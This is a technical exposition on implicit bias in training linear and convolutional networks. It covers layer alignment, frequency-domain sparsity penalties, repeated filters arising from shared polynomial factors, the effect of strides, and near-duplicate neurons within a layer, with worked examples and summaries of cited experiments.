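A dense linear network with one output approaches the ordinary max-margin direction at any depth. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) derive this from the conserved imbalance in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*. The last layer W_N is a single row, so W_NᵀW_N has rank one. W_{N−1}W_{N−1}ᵀ differs from it by a constant matrix, which becomes negligible as the weights grow. W_{N−1} therefore approaches rank one too, and its left singular vector aligns with W_N. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, down to W₁.

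In every layer, the squares of all singular values except the largest add up to at most a constant set by the starting weights. If that constant is 3 and the layer's squared norm has reached 300, the square of the largest singular value makes up at least 99% of it.

Alignment also keeps the product large, because two large layers can have a small product if the second maps the main output direction of the first to zero. Ji and Telgarsky use alignment to prove that the loss goes to zero, provided the starting weights are not a critical point and have no higher loss than the zero classifier. Convergence to the max-margin direction also requires the exponential or logistic loss and support vectors that span the input space, and it holds for almost all such data. They prove similar results for gradient descent with suitably decreasing step sizes. In a preliminary experiment, they also found a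 form of alignment in AlexNet, a nonlinear image network, on CIFAR10.

### A separate balance law at each frequency

In a full-width convolutional classifier, the first N − 1 layers are circular convolutions, which wrap around at the end of the input. Each filter has D entries, the same number as the input. The last layer is an ordinary weight vector. This network can express every linear classifier, as a dense network can, so any difference in what they learn comes from the parameterisation.

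The discrete Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of waves:

β̂[k] = (1/√D) Σ_p β[p] e^{−2πikp/D}

The size of β̂[k] is the strength of the wave with k cycles, and its phase is the wave's position. With this scaling the transform preserves Euclidean length. It also turns circular convolution into multiplication, so with a suitable scaling of the layers

β̂[k] = ŵ₁[k]·ŵ₂[k]···ŵ_N[k]

The network is therefore a diagonal network whose coefficients are frequencies. One can strengthen a wave in one filter and weaken it in another without changing β, which gives a conservation law for each frequency:

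|ŵ_i[k]|² − |ŵ_j[k]|² = constant

With short filters that do not wrap around, gradient flow conserves only the differences of squared norms. In the earlier example with filters (a, b) and (c, d), cd − ab changed because the first and last entries of the end-to-end filter had different gradients. On a circle of two inputs, those entries multiply the same input, so their gradients are equal and gradient flow also conserves cd − ab.

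### The penalty on frequencies

Gunasekar and colleagues study the exponential loss, for almost all separable data sets and starts, with small enough steps. They assume that:

- the loss goes to zero;
- the weights converge in direction, to a classifier with a positive margin;
- the gradient with respect to β converges in direction;
- the phase of every β̂[k] converges.

They prove that β then approaches the direction of a stationary point of this problem:

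minimise (Σ_k |β̂[k]|^{2/N})^{N/2} subject to y_iβ·x_i ≥ 1 for every i

The quantity to minimise is the ℓ_{2/N} penalty on the classifier's frequency coefficients, where N is the number of layers. With two layers this is the ℓ1 norm, and training reaches its global minimum. Adding layers lowers the exponent, which more strongly favours classifiers that use few frequencies.

The penalty comes from a bias in parameter space. Under the same kind of assumptions, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem of minimising their total squared norm subject to the same constraints. The penalty on β follows from the smallest total squared norm that can produce it. At frequency k, the sizes of N factors must multiply to |β̂[k]|, and their squares have the smallest sum, N|β̂[k]|^{2/N}, when the sizes are equal. Summing this over all frequencies gives the penalty, up to a monotone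 transformation.

In a dense network, the layers that produce a given β with the smallest total squared norm are aligned, of rank one and equal in norm, and that total is N‖β‖^{2/N}. The total increases with ‖β‖ at any depth, so depth does not change which β has the smallest total.

### A sine wave and a spike

Two classifiers with 16 weights each can have the same ℓ2 norm, here 1, but different ℓ1 norms in the frequency domain. The first is a spike with a single nonzero weight. Its 16 frequency coefficients all have size ¼, so their ℓ1 norm is 4. The second is a sine wave that completes a whole number of cycles. Only two of its frequency coefficients are nonzero, each of size 0.71, so their ℓ1 norm is 1.41.

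| Layers | Penalty of the spike | Penalty of the sine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 64 | 2.83 |

Suppose the only training example is twice the spike plus a sine that is zero at the spike's position, with label 1. To output 1, a spike classifier needs length ½ and a sine classifier needs length 1, so the spike classifier has the smaller Euclidean norm. The sine classifier has the smaller ℓ1 frequency penalty, 1.41 compared with 2 for the spike classifier.

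The best classifiers combine the spike and the sine. A dense network approaches the direction of the example, in which the spike is twice as large as the sine. A two-layer convolutional network approaches a pure wave with the sine's frequency, shifted by about a tenth of a cycle so that it also responds to the spike. This wave has a penalty of 1.15.

### Small starts show the bias sooner

The convolutional network may take extremely long to get there. In a balanced two-layer network, each |β̂[k]| grows at a relative rate proportional to the gradient at frequency k. In the example, the gradient is proportional to the training input, whose coefficients have size 0.87 at the sine's frequency and 0.5 at all others. So when the coefficient at the sine's frequency grows by a factor of m, the others grow by a factor of m^{0.58}.

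If every β̂[k] starts at size 0.1 and in phase with the input, the wave's coefficients are only about six times as large as the others when the loss reaches 10⁻⁸. For that ratio to reach 100, the loss would have to fall to about e^{−9,700}, which is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. If the coefficients start at size 10⁻⁶ instead, the ratio is above 900 by the time the loss reaches 10⁻⁸.

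*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* reports the same problem in experiments with two inputs and two training examples. After two million steps, with losses of about 10⁻⁵ or lower, the learned classifiers still depended considerably on the starting weights. The theorem describes a limit that training may never approach in practice, though smaller starting weights bring it closer.

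### Which assumptions can go

The same paper replaces some of the 2018 assumptions with a condition one can check before training. At every frequency, the last layer must start smaller than each of the others by a fixed amount. The balance laws preserve these gaps, so the other layers never vanish at any frequency and the last layer can always learn. The paper proves that the loss then falls at least as fast as a constant divided by time, and that the weights converge in direction. Setting the last layer to zero and drawing the others at random meets the condition with probability one.

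The theorem still assumes that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction. The 2021 version claimed to remove this assumption too, but a later correction withdrew the claim. A separate theorem covers two-layer networks trained on a single example, such as the sine or the spike, without any convergence assumption.

The proof covers any linear network that becomes diagonal after a fixed change of basis. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* suggests using this result to design networks, by first choosing the basis in which the solution should be sparse and then designing the network to match.

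### A stationary point need not be the best one

With three or more layers, the exponent 2/N is below one, so the penalty is not convex. Training can then end at a stationary point where the penalty is above its minimum, as in the spike-and-sine example.

Suppose three balanced layers start in phase with the input, with coefficients of size m at frequency k. Growth then speeds up so sharply that the frequency with the largest product of m and the input's coefficient outgrows all the others. If all frequencies start at the same size, this is the sine's frequency. But if frequency zero starts twice as large in every layer, its product is 2 × 0.5 = 1, against 0.87 for the sine. Training then ends at a constant classifier, which depends only on the average of the inputs. Its penalty is 2, higher than the shifted sine's 1.63. Unlike with two layers, the starting weights affect the result no matter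 how long training runs.

Both classifiers are stationary points because, for exponents below one, the stationarity condition restricts the gradient only at frequencies present in β. With two layers, the condition also requires that the gradient be no larger at absent frequencies than at those present, which rules out the constant classifier.

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) examines the same question for the total squared norm of the weights. In dense linear networks, the stationary point that training reaches is always a global optimum, but in diagonal networks it may not even be a local optimum. It may also fail to be a local optimum in two-layer ReLU networks, and on some data sets this happens with positive probability from a random start.

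### Rotations, reflections and other symmetries

Ordinary convolution treats all shifts of the input alike. Group convolutions do the same for other sets of transformations, such as rotations or permutations. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) extends the frequency result to all finite groups.

If the transformations can be applied in any order, as with shifts, the generalised Fourier coefficients are still numbers and the result carries over directly. The proof relies on the theorem that later needed correcting, so it also needs the assumption about the gradient's direction.

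If the order does matter, as with the rotations and reflections of a square, some coefficients are matrices. Convolution multiplies these matrices. The penalty applies to their singular values, again with exponent 2/N, so training favours low-rank coefficients. This theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero and that weights and gradients converge in direction.

Lawrence and colleagues also explain that, for ordinary convolutions, a classifier with few nonzero frequencies must have many nonzero entries. By an uncertainty principle, the product of the two counts is at least D. A spike has one nonzero entry and D nonzero frequencies, and a constant has the reverse. Whether sparsity in frequency helps on new data depends on whether the right classifier has few frequencies, and their experiments measured only the training data.

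In those experiments, three-layer linear group-convolutional networks ended with a smaller Fourier penalty than dense or ordinary convolutional networks. The penalty was then measured in networks with ReLUs, using a linear approximation of the network around each training example. It was again smaller for the group-convolutional networks, both on synthetic data and on digits projected onto a sphere. This suggests a similar local bias in nonlinear networks, though no theorem covers them.

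### Narrow filters and several channels

Practical filters are much narrower than their input. A filter's K entries determine all D of its frequency coefficients, so a narrow filter cannot be large at one frequency and zero at the rest. When K = 1, the filter has the same magnitude at every frequency. The two-layer network is then the model uvx, a number times a vector, and the penalty is the Euclidean norm.

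Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2022), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, study the widths in between for two layers. They define the cost of a classifier as the smallest total squared norm of weights that produces it. This cost is a norm for every K, and a computer can find it by convex optimisation, but it seems to have no simple formula in general. For the spike and for a sine with one cycle over 16 inputs, it can be worked out by hand:

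| Filter width | Cost of the spike | Cost of the sine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.86 |
| 16 | 8 | 2.83 |

Widening the filter makes the sine cheaper and leaves the spike's cost unchanged. At width three, the sine already has a clear advantage.

*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* gives an explicit formula for the direction learned from a single training example x with filters of width two. If x has a positive inner product with its own shift by one position, meaning that neighbouring entries tend to have the same sign, the learned direction is 2x plus the copies of x shifted one step left and right, which smooths x. If the inner product is negative, the direction is 2x minus those copies, which sharpens x.

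Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if the input has a single channel, the cost is the same for any number of output channels at every filter width, even though extra channels add parameters.

Inputs with several channels, such as the three colours of a photograph, change the norm. For filters of width one, it is proportional to the nuclear norm of the matrix with one column per colour, which favours low rank. For full-width filters, it is the sum over frequencies of the Euclidean length of each frequency's coefficients across the colours, which favours using the same few frequencies in every colour. With R input channels and filters of width K, the number of output channels provably stops affecting the norm once it reaches RK, and R is conjectured to be enough.

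These results concern the lowest-cost weights, but gradient descent may stop at another stationary point, so the paper also reports experiments on trained networks. In linear networks trained on two classes of CIFAR10 photographs, the cost varied with the number of output channels below three and stayed nearly constant from three upwards, as conjectured.

They then trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1, 2, 4 or 8 channels to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After rescaling to the same margin, the median squared norm of the weights was about 10.58 for 1 × 1 filters, 4.95 for 3 × 3 and 3.9 for 8 × 8, almost regardless of the number of channels. So on this easy task, the earlier findings that filter width matters and the number of channels does not also held for ReLU networks. The experiment did not test whether those networks favour few frequencies, which cannot be determined from the norm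 of the weights alone.

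## Predicting repeated filters across the layers of a convolutional network

With short filters, a layer can no longer adjust each frequency separately, so the diagonal description of full-width networks does not apply. Polynomials take its place, and for regression they give a definite prediction. With stride one, training either finds the best possible end-to-end filter or ends with layers that repeat each other. The repeated layers may have proportional filters, or their polynomials may share a factor. (Near-duplicate filters within one layer are a separate matter.)

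*Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* derives this prediction for linear networks with one filter per layer and one-dimensional inputs.

### Which end-to-end filters are possible

Earlier, the filter (a, b) became the polynomial a + bx. With a second variable y, (a, b) becomes ay + bx and (a, b, c) becomes ay² + bxy + cx². Composing layers with stride one still multiplies their polynomials. The second variable keeps factors that would otherwise disappear when a filter's last entry is zero. For example, (1, 0, 0) becomes y², which contains the factor y twice, while in x alone it would be the constant 1.

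The end-to-end filter (A, B, C) = (ac, ad + bc, bd) of two filters (a, b) and (c, d) satisfies

B² − 4AC = (ad − bc)²

The right side is never negative, so the network can only produce filters with B² ≥ 4AC. It can produce all of these, because a quadratic with this property has two real linear factors. Equality holds exactly when ad = bc, that is, when the two filters are proportional, so repeated filters form the boundary of the function space.

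For longer networks, the restriction is on the number of real roots, where each real linear factor counts as one root. A filter of width k has a polynomial of degree k − 1. If k is even, the degree is odd, so the polynomial has at least one real root. A network with e layers of even width can therefore produce only end-to-end filters with at least e real roots. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* proves that there is no other restriction. For example, widths (3, 3) can produce every filter of size five. Widths (4, 2) and (3, 2, 2) can both produce exactly the size-five filters with at least two real roots, and widths (2, 2, 2, 2) can produce only those with four.

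### Why training stops where layers share a factor

Let the loss ℓ(W) be convex in the end-to-end filter W. The gradient with respect to the layers is Jᵀ∇ℓ(W), where J is the Jacobian of the end-to-end map. If ∇ℓ(W) is zero, then W minimizes the loss over all filters of its size, because ℓ is convex. At any other critical point, Jᵀ maps the nonzero vector ∇ℓ(W) to zero, so J does not have full rank, and there are directions in which no small change to the layers can move W to first order.

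This can only happen if two layers share a factor. Let p₁ and p₂ be the polynomials of two layers, and change them slightly by u₁ and u₂. By the product rule, W changes by

u₁p₂ + p₁u₂

Suppose that p₁ and p₂ have no common factor and that this change is zero. Then p₁ divides u₁p₂, so it divides u₁. Since u₁ has the same degree as p₁, u₁ = tp₁ for some constant t, and therefore u₂ = −tp₂. The only change that leaves W unchanged is therefore the rescaling of one layer against the other. The layers have k₁ + k₂ entries, so changing them can move W in k₁ + k₂ − 1 independent directions. W has that many entries, so J has full rank. For N layers without common factors, the same argument shows that only the N − 1 independent rescalings leave W unchanged.

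If instead both polynomials contain a factor g, then u₁p₂ + p₁u₂ is a multiple of g whatever the changes are. Training may then stop even though a filter without this factor would fit better. At every critical point, either W is the best filter of its size or two layers share a factor. (A layer of zeros shares every factor.)

This predicts the result of training only if training converges to a critical point. Diederen and colleagues proved in 2026 that gradient flow under squared error converges to one from any starting point and with any strides, if the training inputs span the input space. The proof follows the one for dense networks, adding a step that shows the layers stay bounded when W does. Any polynomial with bounded coefficients splits into linear factors with bounded coefficients, so only the scales of the layers could grow without limit, and the conserved differences of squared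 norms prevent that.

The proof also covers even powers of the error and several smooth versions of the absolute error. It does not cover the logistic loss, for which the weights can grow without bound.

With stride one, gradient flow under squared error therefore always ends either at the best filter or at layers with a common factor.

### Which repetitions fit an architecture

The architecture limits which roots can repeat. Small changes to the layers can always move the roots of W while keeping its repeated roots together. When the layers are at a critical point, no such move improves the fit to first order, so W is a critical point of the loss among all filters with the same pattern of repeated roots.

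Conversely, a filter that is critical among those with its pattern gives a critical point of the network if the layers can divide up its roots so that no layer contains the same root twice. If one layer contained both copies of a double root, changing that layer alone could separate them, which would give training another way to improve the fit. Under squared error and for almost all data sets with at least as many examples as input entries, no critical point has a repeated root within one layer.

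*Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* treats this as a problem of placing balls in bins. Each layer of width k is a bin with capacity k − 1. A real root is a ball of size one, and a pair of complex conjugate roots is a ball of size two. Copies of the same root have the same colour. For typical data, a pattern of roots can occur at a critical point only if its balls can fill the bins with no two balls of the same colour in one bin.

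For end-to-end filters of size five, this allows the following repetitions:

| Roots of the end-to-end filter | Widths (4, 2) | Widths (3, 2, 2) | Widths (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One double and two single real roots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One double real root and a complex pair | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two double real roots | No | Yes | Yes |
| One triple and one single real root | No | Yes | Yes |
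| One quadruple real root | No | No | Yes |

A root can appear at most once in each layer, so deeper networks allow more repetition. Networks with filter widths (4, 2) and (3, 2, 2) have the same function space, but for typical data the critical points of the first correspond to at most 11 nonzero end-to-end filters, and those of the second to at most 36.

### A target that two layers cannot reach

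Take two filters of width two and the target (1, 0, 1), which adds the first and third inputs and ignores the second. If the inputs are whitened, the squared error is proportional to the squared distance between (A, B, C) and the target:

(A − 1)² + B² + (C − 1)²

The network cannot produce the target, because B² − 4AC would be −4. Since the loss is convex, the best filter it can produce lies on the boundary B² = 4AC. On the side nearer to the target, A and C are not negative, and substituting for B² gives

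(A + C − 1)² + 2AC + 1

This is smallest when A + C = 1 and AC = 0. The minima are therefore (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), both with a loss of 1. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 2.

At the first minimum, both layers are multiples of (1, 0), and the network passes on the first input. At the second, both layers are multiples of (0, 1), and the network passes on the third input. Apart from zero, the remaining critical points on this part of the boundary are saddle points at (⅓, ±⅔, ⅓), with a loss of 4/3. They also have repeated filters, proportional to (1, 1) or (1, −1).

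The repeated filter depends on the inputs. If the middle input has variance v and the other two have variance 1, the term 2AC becomes (4v − 2)AC. At v = ½ it vanishes, and every boundary filter with A + C = 1 is a minimum. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* also works out this case. At v = ¼, the minima are (⅔, ±4/3, ⅔), and the two layers are either both multiples of (1, 1), which smooths the input, or both multiples of (1, −1), which takes differences.

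### Equal filters need a balanced start

The shared root makes the two filters proportional but leaves their lengths open. In the example, (γ, 0) and (1/γ, 0) produce (1, 0, 0) for every nonzero γ. The conserved difference of squared norms supplies the missing equation:

γ² − 1/γ² = ‖w₁‖² − ‖w₂‖² at the start

This is the equation for the model ab with target 1, so a large difference at the start leaves one filter much longer than the other. The filters end up equal up to sign (γ = ±1) only if they start balanced. Comparing filters' directions is therefore a better way to find repeated filters in a trained network than comparing their entries.

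The calculation also works for layers of different widths. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* gives an example with widths (4, 2) and the target (2, 0, 5, 0, 2), which has no real roots, so the network cannot represent it. Training starts from the filters (1, 6, 11, 6) and (4, 1), whose squared norms are 194 and 17. It ends at the end-to-end filter (2, 0, 5, 0, 0), with layers proportional to (2, 0, 5, 0) and (1, 0), which share the factor y. Training conserves the difference between the squared norms, 177, so the final filters should be about (4.94, 0, 12.36, 0) and (0.405, 0), and gradient descent reached these values.

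With stride one, swapping two layers of the same width does not change W, so filters that start equal receive equal gradients and stay equal under gradient flow. Such a start can prevent a network from learning a target that needs two different filters. Filters that start different never become exactly equal in finite time, because the paths of gradient flow cannot merge. Two different filters of width two that start balanced can therefore become proportional only in the limit of infinite training time.

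### What gradient descent did on random data

*Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* tests the predictions on five architectures, with 10,000 random data sets for each. Every data set had ten examples, with inputs and outputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The starting weights came from the same distribution. Gradient descent used a step size of 0.01 and stopped when the squared norm of the gradient fell to 10⁻¹⁴. The analysis left out runs that did not reach that threshold within 15,000 steps. It counted roots as equal if they agreed to about one part in 10,000.

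The target for each data set is the filter that fits the data best when the architecture does not restrict it. Even this filter cannot fit ten random outputs exactly, so "zero loss" below means that the network fitted the data as well as the target does.

For widths (2, 2), 34.2% of the targets lay outside the function space, and all the runs on those targets ended with two proportional filters. All the runs on the other 65.8% reached zero loss. The table compares these results with those for the other architectures. Where the table gives a range, the two figures are for runs that started with an end-to-end filter with four real roots and runs that started with one with two.

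| Filter widths | Targets out of reach | Zero loss on reachable targets with only real roots | Zero loss on reachable targets with two real roots and a complex pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 34.2% | 100% | – |
| (2, 2, 2) | 75% | 99.7% | – |
| (4, 2) | 22.1% | 100% | 83–87% |
| (3, 2, 2) | 22.3% | 99.6–100% | 46–62% |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 95.2% | 99.7% | – |

The last column shows most clearly that the extra layer makes targets harder to reach. Widths (4, 2) and (3, 2, 2) can produce the same filters, but the deeper network missed reachable targets much more often. Part of the difference comes from the starting weights, because random filters of widths (3, 2, 2) more often begin with four real roots. But the deeper network also did worse from the same kind of start. From four real roots, the (4, 2) network succeeded 83% of the time and the (3, 2, 2) network 46%. From two real roots, the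 rates were 87% and 62%.

A likely reason is that a filter of width two always has a real root. To fit a complex pair, two real roots must meet and leave the real line, which they can only do within one layer. If the two roots that meet belong to different layers, they form a double root and training can get stuck there. With widths (3, 2, 2), only the layer of width three can hold a complex pair, and it has just two roots. The wide layer of the (4, 2) network has three, so the two roots that need to meet are more likely to be in the same layer.

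When the network could not represent the target, every run ended with a repeated root, but often not at the best available filter. With widths (2, 2, 2), about 70% of these runs ended with one double root, and their average loss was 0.224. The other 30% ended with three proportional filters, and their average loss was 0.709. With widths (2, 2, 2, 2), about one run in six ended with all four filters proportional.

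Some runs with widths (4, 2) and (3, 2, 2) did not find the best filter. The best filter for an unreachable target must lie on the boundary of the function space, but between 5% and 8% of the runs with widths (4, 2) and between 13% and 18% of those with widths (3, 2, 2) ended in the interior.

The starting weights often decided the outcome. A second experiment used 500 targets and 50 starts for each. With widths (2, 2), only 4.2% of the targets led to more than one final filter, compared with 77.5% with widths (3, 2, 2).

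### A worse fit, not a choice among perfect fits

Repeated filters can also result from a spurious critical point in a network that can produce every filter of its end-to-end size. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* gives an example with filter widths (2, 3) and the target (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1). Besides the exact solution, the loss has a local minimum where the two layers share a root and the end-to-end filter is about (1.000, 1.000, 0.106, 0.003).

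In dense linear networks with a convex loss, spurious critical points are always saddle points. This is because many different choices of layer weights give the same end-to-end matrix, and one can move continuously among them, without changing the loss, to a point where the gradient is no longer zero. In a stride-one convolutional network, rescaling the layers is the only continuous change that preserves a nonzero end-to-end filter. Rescaling always turns a critical point into another critical point, so spurious critical points cannot be escaped this way.

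This makes repeated filters a different kind of bias from the others so far. In plain regression or matrix factorisation, many solutions fit the data perfectly and training reaches a particular one. Here the data usually determine a single best filter, and training ends with repeated filters because the architecture cannot produce that filter or because training stops at a spurious minimum before reaching it. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* describes gradient descent as biased towards repeated filters, which is a fair description of where the runs end. But when there are fewer examples than filter entries, many filters fit perfectly, and the theorems give no reason to expect training to reach the ones with repeated factors.

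How often filters repeat in the experiment also depends on the random targets. These networks would rarely learn repeated filters on a task whose best filter has only real roots.

The theory covers one filter per layer, one-dimensional inputs, stride one and no nonlinearity. Practical convolutional networks usually break at least three of these conditions. With several channels, the layers multiply matrices of polynomials, and the factorisation argument does not apply directly.

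### Larger strides and images

Strides above one remove the effect for typical data. *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks* proves this under squared error for almost all data sets with at least as many examples as the end-to-end filter has entries. If every stride except possibly the last is above one, each critical point gives either the zero filter or an ordinary interior point of the function space. At an interior point, the layers do not share the kind of factor that lowers the rank of J, and the filter is also critical for the loss in function space, so the critical point is not spurious.

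Counting dimensions shows why the stride matters. With widths (2, 2) and stride one, the end-to-end filters of repeated layers form a two-dimensional family. For whitened inputs, training can stop at one of these filters only if its difference from the target is perpendicular to every direction in which the layers can move W. Those directions span two of the three dimensions, which leaves one for the difference. Adding this one to the family's two gives three, the dimension of the space of targets, so training can end at repeated filters for a sizeable share of all targets.

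With widths (3, 2) and stride two, the polynomials of the layers are ay² + bxy + cx² and dy² + ex². They lower the rank of J only if the first is a multiple of the second, which requires b = 0 and (a, c) proportional to (d, e). The resulting end-to-end filters again form a two-dimensional family. Changing the layers can still move W in three of five directions, which leaves two dimensions for the difference. The total is four dimensions, but the space of targets has five, so the targets that could lead to such a repetition have zero volume.

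A larger stride does not make the network fit better. With widths (3, 2), the function space becomes a four-dimensional surface, and nearly every target lies off it. Training can only reach a point on the surface, and there is no reason to expect the layers at that point to repeat each other.

If only some strides are greater than one, filters can still repeat across layers connected by a stride of one. For example, in a network with widths (2, 2, 2) and strides (1, 2, 1), the first two filters can become proportional.

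Filters for images behave more like the strided case, even at stride one. Two 2 × 2 filters produce a 3 × 3 filter with nine entries. The two layers have eight entries in total, and scaling one up while scaling the other down by the same factor leaves the end-to-end filter unchanged, so they can move it in at most seven directions. J therefore never has full rank, the argument for a common factor no longer applies, and training can stop at a poor fit without any repetition.

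It is not known in general how good the endpoint is. For one-dimensional inputs and strides above one, Achour and colleagues rule out the zero filter as the endpoint for almost all data and initializations, but they do not rule out a local minimum that is worse than the best filter the network can produce. Diederen and colleagues leave open when gradient flow reaches a global minimum.

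## Recognising near-duplicate filters within one layer

The previous section described filters repeated across different layers. Training can also make many neurons or filters in the same layer point in nearly the same direction, but this has a different cause. Names for this effect include clustering, condensation and, when it happens at the start of training, early alignment.

In a ReLU layer, such neurons are redundant. If one has incoming weights w and another has αw, with α > 0, then

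a₁ReLU(αw·x) + a₂ReLU(w·x) = (αa₁ + a₂)ReLU(w·x)

so one neuron can replace both. If the 1,000 neurons of a layer point in only three directions, three neurons can do the same job.

### Small neurons turn before they grow

Take a two-layer network h(x) = Σ a_jReLU(w_j·x), trained on half the squared error. Gradient flow gives

dw_j/dt = a_jD_j and da_j/dt = w_j·D_j

Here D_j is the sum of (y_k − h(x_k))x_k over the examples on which neuron j is active, divided by the total number of examples. While all the weights are tiny, h is almost zero, so D_j is approximately the sum of y_kx_k over those active examples, divided by the same total. D_j then depends on the neuron only through its set of active examples, so neurons active on the same examples have the same D.

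By the per-neuron balance law, |a_j| and ‖w_j‖ stay equal if they start equal. For such a neuron with a positive outgoing weight, let φ be the angle between w and D. Then

dφ/dt = −‖D‖ sin φ and d(ln‖w‖)/dt = ‖D‖ cos φ

A neuron's length does not affect how fast it turns, but a shorter neuron takes longer to grow to ordinary size. Suppose ‖D‖ = 1 and w starts perpendicular to D with length 0.0001. At time 4, w is within about 2 degrees of D, but its length is still only 0.0027, so the neuron hardly affects the output. It would reach length 1 at about time 9.9. If w started ten times shorter, it would reach length 1 later by 2.3, but the turning time would not change.

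A neuron with a negative outgoing weight turns away from D instead. As a neuron turns, its set of active examples can change, and D changes with it. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove that almost all neurons either settle near one of a few directions fixed by the data or become inactive on every example. They assume that the function guiding the turning has no saddle points. Each set of active examples has at most one such direction, and usually most sets have none. Most earlier studies of complete training runs used data with only one or two such directions. *Compressive Sensing* describes the extension to more than two layers as still widely open.

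### Learning a single neuron

Neurons that align early in training may still separate as they grow. In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) prove that they stay together when a single ReLU neuron, the teacher, generated the targets and every training input lies within 45 degrees of the teacher's weights. Neurons with positive outgoing weights first gather into a bundle, while those with negative ones switch off. The bundle then grows and turns towards the teacher without splitting, and the loss goes to zero.

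For any fixed size of the starting weights, neurons in the same bundle generally still differ by small angles after training. In the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero, all nonzero neurons of the trained network point in the teacher's direction. The proof requires starting weights that are exponentially small in the number of examples. In experiments with 200 neurons and much larger starting weights, the largest angle between active neurons was still smaller when the starting weights were smaller.

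This solution does not always have the smallest norm. Chistikov and colleagues show that, for some data sets, an exact fit whose neurons point in different directions has a smaller total squared norm than any whose neurons are all aligned.

### Why a wide network can do better on XOR detection

In *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, Brutzkus and Globerson (2018) study inputs made of pairs of numbers, each 1 or −1. An input is positive if it contains the pair (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A convolutional network applies each filter to every pair and keeps the filter's largest response. It then adds the responses of half the filters and subtracts those of the other half. Four filters, one for each possible pair, can represent the rule exactly.

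Training changes only the filters, so the balance law does not apply here. The filters cluster because those that start nearest to the same positive pair receive almost the same updates, each a multiple of that pair.

The experiment used 12 training examples and 100 runs for each width, from 4 to 200 filters. Networks with four filters fitted the training data in 62 of the 100 runs, and those with 20 or more did so in every run. Test error fell as the width grew, even among runs that fitted the training data perfectly.

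If every positive training example contains all four pairs, a narrow network can fit the data by detecting (1, 1) and ignoring (−1, −1). It then fails on new inputs whose only positive pair is (−1, −1). On training sets of this kind, a network with four filters reaches such an incomplete solution with probability at least about 0.69, while networks with at least 240 filters learn the full rule with high probability.

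The single-pair case, the classic XOR problem, shows why width helps. The two added filters must start on opposite sides, one active on (1, 1) and the other on (−1, −1), which happens with probability ½. The same holds for the two subtracted filters, so a four-filter network starts correctly a quarter of the time. With 20 added filters, the chance that all start on the same side is about 1 in 500,000.

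Brutzkus and Globerson attribute the better generalisation to this wider exploration together with clustering, which keeps the solution simple. Their theory supports the role of exploration more directly than that of clustering. The network's output depends only on which of the four pairs an input contains, so a network of any width can distinguish at most 15 kinds of input, and extra filters give it little opportunity to overfit.

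Their experiment on MNIST digits is better evidence that the clusters contain the useful information. They trained 120 filters of size 3 × 3 on 6,000 images and grouped them into four clusters. Most filters were much closer to their cluster's centre than random filters were. A network with four filters, fixed at the cluster centres, nearly matched the test error of the large network and did better than a four-filter network trained in the usual way.

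### How common duplicates are in networks trained on images

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Initial Condensation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on 500 CIFAR10 images. One network had three convolutional layers, each with 32 channels, 5 × 5 filters and tanh activations. While its training accuracy was still below 20%, nearly all the filters in the second and third layers pointed in one of two opposite directions, and nearly all those in the first layer pointed along one of two such pairs of directions. The filters in each layer still formed clear groups when training accuracy reached 100%. They also prove that the filters of two-layer convolutional networks with small initial weights converge to one or a few directions within a finite time.

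For a layer with 32 input and 32 output channels, for example, the formula used to set the starting weights gives a standard deviation of about 0.0000016, roughly 20,000 times smaller than under Xavier initialisation.

RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller (2017), in *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, found many duplicates in dense networks trained on CIFAR10 but few in convolutional ones. They linked any two first-layer neurons whose weight vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and counted the resulting groups:

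| First-layer neurons | Groups without dropout | Groups with dropout rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 95 |
| 500 | 277 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 356 | 368 |

Fewer groups mean more duplicates, so the share of duplicates rose with width. Dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, reduced this share only slightly. In the convolutional networks, near-duplicates were uncommon in the first layer and absent from later ones.

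The tiny starting weights probably explain much of the difference from Zhou and colleagues' results. Grouping can also depend on a layer's depth in the network. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) found clear groups of filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, but much weaker grouping in the first.

### When training produces diverse filters

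The gradient depends on the current errors, so training does not favour diverse filters just because they let a layer compute more functions. A filter that would be useful only for some other task does not reduce those errors.

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where diverse and aligned neurons fit equally well. The target is a linear function θ·x, up to scale, and the inputs are Gaussian. Two neurons are enough to fit it exactly, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. With four or more, there are infinitely many other exact fits. For example, if θ has length 1, one pair of opposite neurons can compute u·x and another v·x, where u and v are unit vectors at 60 degrees on either side of θ. Their sum is θ·x. The gradient is zero at every such fit, so training that started at one would stay there.

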